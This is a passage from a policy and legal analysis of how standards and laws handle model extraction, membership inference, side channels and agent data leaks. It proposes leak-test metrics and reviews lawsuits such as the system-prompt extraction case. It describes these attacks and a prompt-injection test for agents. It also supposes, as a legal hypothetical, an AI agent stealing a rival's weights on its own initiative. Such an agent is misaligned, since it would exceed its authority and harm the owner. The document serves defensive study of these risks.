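Side channels fit the definition poorly. A second note says that confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which doesn't describe a magnetic field or the traffic on a memory bus. Packet sizes could arguably count as part of a response. But the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and a network engineer might find nothing wrong with a chatbot whose encryption works as designed. The team applying the draft and the network team could then each reasonably assume that the other would pad the packets.

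The draft has one clause on confidentiality testing and another on acceptance criteria. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But the acceptance criteria share a page with parts of at least three other clauses, which leaves little room for a pass mark for each attack, so providers will probably have to set many pass marks themselves. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, they may also use an alternative and justify it in their documentation.

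Weaknesses in the first edition of prEN 18282 may take time to fix. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for the AI standards. If the comment stage ends in approval, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this shortcut, a test that a commenter reported missing in July 2026 might be added only after the first edition had taken effect.

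Outsiders also have trouble following the process. The German standards body charges at least €149.80 for the draft, a trivial sum for a company but enough to deter a job applicant who wants to know what "appropriate" means. On November 27, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

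### ETSI and the United Kingdom

ETSI, a third European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223) in 2025. The specification applies to every kind of deployed AI, including systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. ETSI has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles.

ETSI requires ("shall") developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but only recommends ("should") that they check whether its outputs let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. A developer could therefore meet the testing requirement without trying to extract anything. The recommended check covers only extraction by users and the businesses that run the system, not by someone eavesdropping on the network.

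The requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks has a similar gap, because ETSI defines these attacks as specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes. This definition excludes an attacker who learns a model's weights from correct answers, since that causes neither.

Some of ETSI's other requirements are more useful against theft. Anyone who offers an API must apply controls against attacks through it, and ETSI gives the example of limiting the query rate to make reverse engineering harder. Developers must protect confidential weights and training data in proportion to the risk. They must also manage the risks of unnecessary functions, which could reasonably include log probabilities that no customer needs. The most relevant rule for agents is that an AI system must have only the permissions it needs on other systems. This would limit what a hijacked mail assistant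 could send out, but ETSI doesn't require anyone to test whether data escapes.

The ETSI specification grew out of the UK government's voluntary code of practice. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, explains how to follow the code and warns that model extraction can expose trade secrets. It therefore treats a purely commercial loss as a security problem, while the AI Act is mainly about harm to people.

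One of the guide's examples is a fraud-detection system, a type of system the AI Act exempts from its high-risk rules. But the British code is voluntary, and Sotiropoulos does not explain how to verify that a company has met each provision, which the guide assigns to standards bodies and the certification industry.

### Spain's guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding cybersecurity guide to help companies prepare for Article 15 while they wait for the harmonised standards. The guide names extraction, membership inference and inversion attacks, although the English version sometimes calls inversion attacks "investment attacks", presumably because the Spanish word *inversión* means both.

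AESIA covers side channels much more clearly than the other texts do. It warns that power use, response times and electromagnetic emissions can reveal a model's architecture or parameters, and it calls for countermeasures in both hardware and software.

The guide also gives some support for reading Article 15 less narrowly. AESIA says that attackers may be legitimate users, such as someone who extracts other people's earlier queries. It also counts employees who act outside their role as unauthorised third parties. A court wouldn't have to agree, but this is how one national authority expects companies to read the phrase.

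AESIA recommends regular audits and a red team that attacks the model with different amounts of inside knowledge. The provider sets the minimum frequency of audits. In one worked example, a maker of workplace attendance software chooses quarterly internal reviews and an annual external audit.

The guide's structure is less helpful, because its breakdown of Article 15(5) has no section on confidentiality attacks. The sections cover altered use, manipulated data, adversarial attacks and system flaws. Extraction and inversion appear under adversarial attacks, alongside inputs that make a model err. A company that used the headings as a checklist could overlook extraction and inversion.

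### The EU code for general-purpose models

None of these documents is a harmonised standard for the most powerful general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested one, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead directs providers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

The code's security chapter is mainly about stolen weights. Companies that sign it set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. This is close to RAND's SL3. The measures include encrypting the weights, restricting which people and programs can reach them, and limiting how fast data can leave through interfaces with access to them. The code also calls for security reviews and red-teaming.

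This addresses the threat of a thief copying 2 terabytes out of a data centre, but is much less relevant to distillation, membership inference or eavesdropping, none of which needs access to the weights. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download. The exemption makes sense for systemic risk, because stealing the weaker model would give an attacker no new dangerous ability, but it doesn't protect people whose records are in that model's training data.

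### What a content test measures

China's requirements for generative AI services define security largely by outputs. The national cybersecurity standards committee published its basic security requirements for these services, TC260-003, in February 2024. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Most concern content, such as material that endangers national security, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. A separate test checks that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

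These tests can catch some leaks. Violations of privacy and of personal information rights are two of the 31 risks, so a model that recites a stranger's phone number should lose marks. But the minimum is 20 questions for each risk, or 40 out of 2,000 for the two. A model could leak personal information in all 40 answers and still score 98% if it answered every other question correctly.

A distiller who sends 10,000 ordinary coding questions would lower the score even less, because all the answers could be acceptable. So would an eavesdropper who measures packet sizes, since measuring them doesn't change the content of the reply.

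China's rules include some protections against data leakage. For instance, providers need users' permission to train on what they type. The 2024 draft of the national standard also asked providers to monitor inputs for attacks such as data theft, and to separate training systems from those that serve the public. But these were instructions for running a service, and they had no pass mark like the one for content.

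### The texts compared

| Text | Model extraction | Training-data inference | Side channels | Outbound data | Test or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Named | Named | Not in its definition of confidentiality attacks | Defines indirect prompt injection | Includes a clause on confidentiality testing |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Covered as reverse engineering | Named | Not named | Limits an AI system's permissions | Requires security tests; only recommends a test for leaks |
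| UK code and guide | Named | Named | Not in the guide's list of common threats | Lists information disclosure | Voluntary; guide omits verification |
| Spain's guide | Named | Named | Named | Suggests data loss prevention tools | Recommends audits and red-teaming |
| EU Code of Practice | Covers theft of weights | Not a focus | Not a focus | Limits the output of interfaces to the weights | Security reviews and red-teaming |
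| China's requirements | Not a focus | Not a focus | Not a focus | Personal information in replies | Numerical tests of content |

### What would a usable test measure?

A test for leaks has to specify what the attacker can see and how much they can spend. A result from a service that returns only decisions is weak evidence about one that returns probabilities, because the second is much easier to copy.

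For model extraction, a tester could measure the number of queries needed to reach a given fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. But raw fidelity can be misleading. If a bank's model flags one transaction in 200 as fraud, a worthless "copy" that approves everything agrees with it 99.5% of the time. The tester can correct for this in the same way as for lucky guesses in attribute inference, with

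excess fidelity = (*F* − *F*₀)/(1 − *F*₀),

where *F* is the copy's fidelity and *F*₀ is what an attacker could achieve without querying the model. The worthless copy scores zero. A copy with 99.9% fidelity scores 0.004/0.005, or 0.8, so it has captured most of what was worth stealing.

For memorised text, the natural measure is the probability of extracting a passage within a fixed number of attempts. Failing to extract it in a test is weak evidence that an attacker would fail too. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a patient's record, a tester who makes 10,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but an attacker who makes 100,000 will almost certainly succeed.

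The developer can get a better measurement by calculating the probability of a passage directly from the model's scores for each token, as Hayes and colleagues did. This takes far less computation than sampling and can detect passages too unlikely to appear in any practical number of attempts. It works best if the provider runs the test or gives an auditor the same access, which is a good reason not to rely only on outside testers. Developers can also plant random strings in fine-tuning data and measure how easily they can be extracted. Recovering one proves a leak because nobody could have guessed it.

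Side channels need a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answers. One option is the average number of bits leaked per request:

leakage = *H*(secret) − *H*(secret | observation),

where *H* is the uncertainty in bits, before and after the attacker makes an observation. Green's timing attack leaked about 0.1 bits per request, which is enough to steal a password in 1,600 requests. A trillion weights at 16 bits each would take 160 trillion. The same leak is serious for one asset and irrelevant for the other, so a single limit for all secrets would make no sense.

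An average can also hide severe leaks that affect only a few people. If one request in 1,000 reveals a 20-bit secret and the rest reveal nothing, the average leak is only 0.02 bits per request. A test for leaks of personal data should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average.

Agents need a simpler test. The tester puts fake passwords in a mailbox, plants instructions in a web page and watches everything the agent sends out, including requests for images and web addresses. Checking only the final answer would repeat the mistake of the content tests. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent leaks a password within, say, 15 attempts. The test should also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that never sends anything would get a perfect security score.

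### Do fixed tests age too quickly?

The strongest argument against writing such tests into a standard is that attackers change methods faster than committees can update standards, so a company could pass last year's test and still be vulnerable to theft. Article 15 first applies nineteen months after the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, whereas researchers found a new way to expose OpenAI's hidden reasoning within about two months of the company's August repairs.

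Developers can also train models against a published test, much as OpenAI trained against its own automated attacker. If Gray Swan's collection of attacks became the legal standard, companies would have a strong incentive to prepare for those specific attacks.

These are good reasons to keep a list of attacks out of the standard itself, but they apply much less to the measurements. Queries per unit of fidelity will still mean the same thing after someone invents a better extraction attack, though the number will fall. A standard could specify the measure, the attacker's access and the budget, and leave the attacks to a separate list that specialists update every few months. Some attacks could stay secret until the assessment to make it harder to train for the test.

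Some limits on leakage hold against any attack, including better classifiers published later. If a service pads every packet to one of four sizes, each packet's size can reveal at most two bits. Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee for membership inference. Such limits can still be too loose to be reassuring. The sizes of 300 packets could reveal up to 600 bits, and the limit on size doesn't cover what timing reveals.

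Retesting is the harder part because it costs money and makes compliance less predictable. prEN 18282 has a clause on events in a system's life that trigger new tests, and ETSI recommends treating a major update like a new model. A serious new attack should also trigger retesting, since it may not coincide with a new version or an annual audit. A company that passed in good faith could reasonably ask for time to fix the problem before losing its certificate. Meanwhile, its customers should be able to see when the system was last tested and against which attacks.

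## Which other laws treat extraction as a breach?

In the United States, someone who breaks into a server and copies a model's weights violates both computer-crime and trade-secret law, even if nobody is hurt and the model still works. A customer who copies a model's abilities through its API may have breached only a contract. New state laws on frontier AI would rarely require the developer to report either loss. European data protection law applies only if personal data is exposed.

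### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights or exfiltration of them counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

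Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the best American model in January. This rule does not require the developer to tell California. If somebody uses the copy in June to build a weapon that kills a person, the developer must report the theft within 15 days of discovering the incident, though a report would have been much more useful in January. SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it covers only critical safety incidents, so it applies to stolen weights only after somebody has been hurt.

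The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same injury condition but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same condition and deadline.

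New York originally chose a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill that passed in 2025, under which theft of weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. That seems a much better trigger for a warning system, although developers would have had to judge the risk quickly and with little information.

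Copying a model's abilities doesn't count as a breach under any of the three laws, because the laws define weights as the numbers inside the frontier model, and a distilled model has its own. An earlier text from the New York State Senate treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This would have imposed safety duties on whoever made the copy, but it wouldn't have protected the original developer. The amended act leaves this provision out.

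A purely financial loss might be reportable because the three laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and property can be intangible. A frontier model's weights could well be worth that much. But the loss has to come from a frontier model doing something on a short list, such as committing what would be theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that stole a rival's weights on its own initiative might therefore trigger a report, but a human who stole the same file would not. Even then, a lawyer could argue that the owner of a copied file has lost nothing. The California State Assembly's analysis says that lost equity value doesn't count, which would rule out a fall in the company's share price.

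The laws give theft more weight in their planning requirements. In California and New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". "Transfer" plainly covers copying, which the AI Act's "alter" does not. The developers must follow their own frameworks, but neither law sets a minimum level of protection. Illinois will require similar frameworks from 2028, with annual independent audits.

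Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force since October, comes closest to recognising theft without injury, because it refers to exfiltration of weights that causes either injury or loss of property, including intangible property. But it uses these words only to define which employees its whistleblower rules cover, and it doesn't require developers to report incidents. It also defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system, so quietly copying the weights would not count as one.

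All of these laws may be temporary. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by the security group disclose.io, describes a federal bill, H.R. 9925, that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill was introduced in July 2026 and had no hearing scheduled as of August 24.

### Does breaking the terms of service make access unauthorised?

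The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-crime law, covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A hacker who copies a bank's fraud-detection model is covered as soon as the copy is made, even if they alter nothing.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to apply to paying customers because of the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to see the information even though he looked it up for an improper reason. Under the Court's test, which it compared to a gate that is either up or down, a person exceeds authorised access by entering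 areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

A customer who collects answers to train a rival model is in much the same position as Van Buren, because the provider allows the customer to have the answers but not to use them that way. On this reading, breaking a ban on distillation doesn't make the access unauthorised. However, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised or whether contracts and policies can as well. A provider could therefore argue that a company's access is unauthorised if a rule bars the company from the service altogether.

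The argument is stronger when the customer lies about who they are. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may violate the CFAA and may also be wire fraud. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that, for the same reason, the CFAA may fit distillation more directly than trade-secret law does. This seems right at least for a company that comes back under new names after the provider bans it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company lacked authorisation once it ignored a letter telling it to stop and got around Facebook's technical blocks.

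The legal case is easiest to make when someone uses stolen credentials. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold access to its OpenAI models using credentials stolen from customers. CNAS notes that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so even a strong claim can be hard to enforce.

*Van Buren* also makes the CFAA harder to use against insiders. An engineer who is allowed to open the weights for work and copies them for a rival has misused access the company gave them, as the sergeant did. The CFAA may not apply unless the engineer also got past a restriction, so the company would need to rely on trade-secret law.

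How the law applies to hidden reasoning is even less certain. A provider would argue that encryption is a closed gate. A customer who replayed an encrypted block could reply that the provider's own software decrypted the block in response to a valid request. *Van Buren* doesn't settle which of them is right.

This uncertainty also affects people who look for leaks in order to report them. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should decline cases about good-faith security research, but disclose.io points out that the policy gives researchers no enforceable rights. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. None of the state laws above adds protection for such research.

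### Reverse engineering or theft?

Trade-secret law applies when someone improperly acquires, uses or discloses a secret. The information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Model weights on a guarded server easily meet this definition. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering. A purely commercial loss is enough, even if nobody is injured and nothing is altered.

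Trade secret law gives the weakest protection to the models that are easiest to copy. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that information isn't a trade secret if others can readily ascertain it by proper means, which traditionally include fairly easy reverse engineering. If any customer can work out the three numbers in the lender's credit model from three permitted queries, the lender may have no trade secret left to protect. A frontier model's full weights are far safer legally, because nobody knows how to compute them from the model's answers.

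The best-known lawsuit over this kind of extraction concerned a system prompt. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get into the tool and then prompting it to reveal its instructions. The complaint alleged dozens of such attempts and also included claims under the CFAA, copyright law and contract law.

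According to JD Supra, Pathway moved to dismiss the case in June, arguing that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. In a later filing, Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified any trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. Gershenson and Pope note that courts usually give much less protection to what users can see than to what is hidden from them, and a system prompt is normally hidden. They compare the alleged method to giving a spy truth serum. But Troutman (2025) asks whether details that a model freely discloses can still be a trade secret. An instruction not to disclose them looks like a weak measure if it is a company's only protection, since researchers have repeatedly gotten models to ignore such instructions. OpenEvidence's best point was probably the alleged use of someone else's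 credentials, because misrepresentation is an improper means regardless of what the model then reveals.

The Pathway case ended without answering these questions. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could sue again, and it planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled their suits against each other in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

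An older case about insurance quotes may be a better guide to distillation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but a hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held that the quotes being public didn't make it proper to take so many, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. A provider could make the same argument about 13 million exchanges with its model. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, and by taking enough of them the hacker copied a large piece of it. A model writes new answers on request, and no number of them adds up to a copy of its weights.

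The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also allows people to study and test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. Its preamble adds that a contract can rule out reverse engineering, unless other law limits such contracts. A ban on extraction in the terms of service might therefore carry more weight in Europe. However, the directive's wording could also support the argument that people may study publicly available products despite such a ban.

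### When does extraction become a data breach?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids the AI Act's difficulty with the word "alter". It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access, so copying the data without changing it is enough. The dispute is over whether a model contains personal data.

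In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods have to be insignificant, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board rejected a general rule that language models store no personal data, which Hamburg's data protection authority had argued for that July on the grounds that training turns the text into numbers. Under such a rule, stealing a model's weights could never be a data breach.

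The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as tests for membership inference, regurgitated text and model inversion. It doesn't say how low the probability of extraction must be to count as insignificant. Hayes and colleagues' membership attack confidently identified some records, but extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts, or $230 at a tenth of a cent each. That is a lot to pay for trivial information about a stranger but very little for a politician's medical record, so a sensible assessment has to consider who might want the data as well as the average cost of getting it.

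If the model isn't anonymous, stealing its weights is a breach of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A developer who has tested only the filtered chatbot would underestimate the risk from stolen weights. A company that only hosts the model for a customer must inform that customer without undue delay.

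It is less clear whether extraction through queries counts as a personal data breach, because there must also have been a breach of security. When a chatbot outputs someone's phone number to an ordinary user, the provider may have broken other GDPR rules, such as the duty to process data lawfully, without a security failure. The argument for a breach is stronger when an attacker gets around a safeguard meant to keep the number private. It is strongest when an agent sends a user's mailbox to a stranger, because that disclosure is clearly unauthorised.

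In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. Its status for each holder depends on whether that holder could reasonably identify the people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR, so that information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify someone from it.

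That could matter a lot for stolen models. A small company running a model might argue that the weights aren't personal data in its hands because it has no means of extracting anyone's details, even though a skilled thief could. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition. The Commission's proposal would also require organizations to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026.

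### Federal action on distillation

The White House's science office addressed distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026. CNAS reports that the office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns and previewed steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold those responsible to account. The memorandum sets government policy, but only Congress can make distillation a federal crime.

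The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously the day before the memorandum came out, and CNAS still described it as a proposal in June.

Export rules are poorly suited to dealing with extraction. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. According to CNAS, as of June the department didn't treat cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items. Listing a distiller could therefore cut it off from American chips while leaving American companies free to answer its prompts. CNAS and Just Security recommend an executive order under emergency economic powers, which could ban such services directly.

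The government can use these measures without a court agreeing that distillation is theft. To add a company to the Entity List, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US interests, according to Just Security. That makes the measures quicker than a prosecution, but also easier to get wrong. A company facing sanctions should be able to challenge mistakes like the wrong dates in the agencies' September advisory.

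### Is distillation only a breach of contract?

People who see distillation as a contract matter point out that the distiller receives only what the provider sells. The distiller hasn't entered a protected part of the system, and the provider objects to how the customer used the answers. If that were a crime, trivial breaches of a company's rules might be crimes too. The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Van Buren*, where the government's reading of the law might have made it a crime for employees to check the news on a work computer.

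CNAS's own definition gives this view some support. It counts getting around a provider's contractual restrictions as unauthorised access, but only when the copying serves a foreign adversary. An American start-up that did the same thing would fall outside the definition. On this view, whether distillation is a national security issue depends far more on who ends up with the abilities than on how they were copied.

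Contract law is a poor remedy, however. It binds only people who agreed to the terms, so it doesn't apply to a company that buys other people's saved conversations or trains on a model that somebody else distilled. A provider with a good claim would still have to identify the customer behind the false names and collect damages abroad. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose testimony Just Security cites, asked Congress to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that existing laws don't clearly cover it.

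Deception seems to be the most sensible line between breach of contract and fraud. A customer who opens an account in their own name and breaks a rule about training has breached a contract. A company that uses thousands of false identities to return after being banned has probably committed fraud, whether or not anyone owned the answers it collected. Engineers have to defend against both in much the same way.

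### The test cases under each law

The eavesdropper in the AI Act test cases, who records packet sizes on a Wi-Fi network, hasn't entered the provider's computer, so wiretapping law is a more natural place to look than the CFAA. Under the GDPR, the topic of an identifiable person's conversation is personal data, and health information, such as an illness or the patient's record in the same test cases, is especially sensitive. But the provider will seldom learn that anyone was listening, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only once it knows.

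A researcher who shows that a patient's record was in the training data may have revealed a diagnosis, which is arguably an unauthorised disclosure. If the researcher tells only the provider, the risk to the patient may be low enough that the provider doesn't have to notify anyone. The disclosure would be much more serious if an insurer learned the same thing.

The table assumes that the GDPR applies to the organisation and that the state laws are all in force.

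| Case | State frontier AI laws | CFAA | Trade-secret law | GDPR breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies a bank's fraud-detection model | No; the model is too small | Yes | Yes | Only if the model contains personal data |
| Customer computes a frontier model's last layer | Reportable only if death or injury results | Probably not | Uncertain; may be lawful reverse engineering | Probably not |
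| Customer solves for the lender's three numbers | No | Probably not | Weak claim; the numbers are too easy to work out | No |
| Rival distils a frontier model through false accounts | No | Possible, because of the false identities | Possible, but the answers may not be secrets | Only if personal data escapes |
| Eavesdropper infers a patient's illness from packet sizes | No | Probably not | No | Arguably, if the provider finds out |
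| Researcher shows that a patient's record was in the training data | No | Probably not, if the queries were permitted | Probably not | Arguably; notification depends on the risk |
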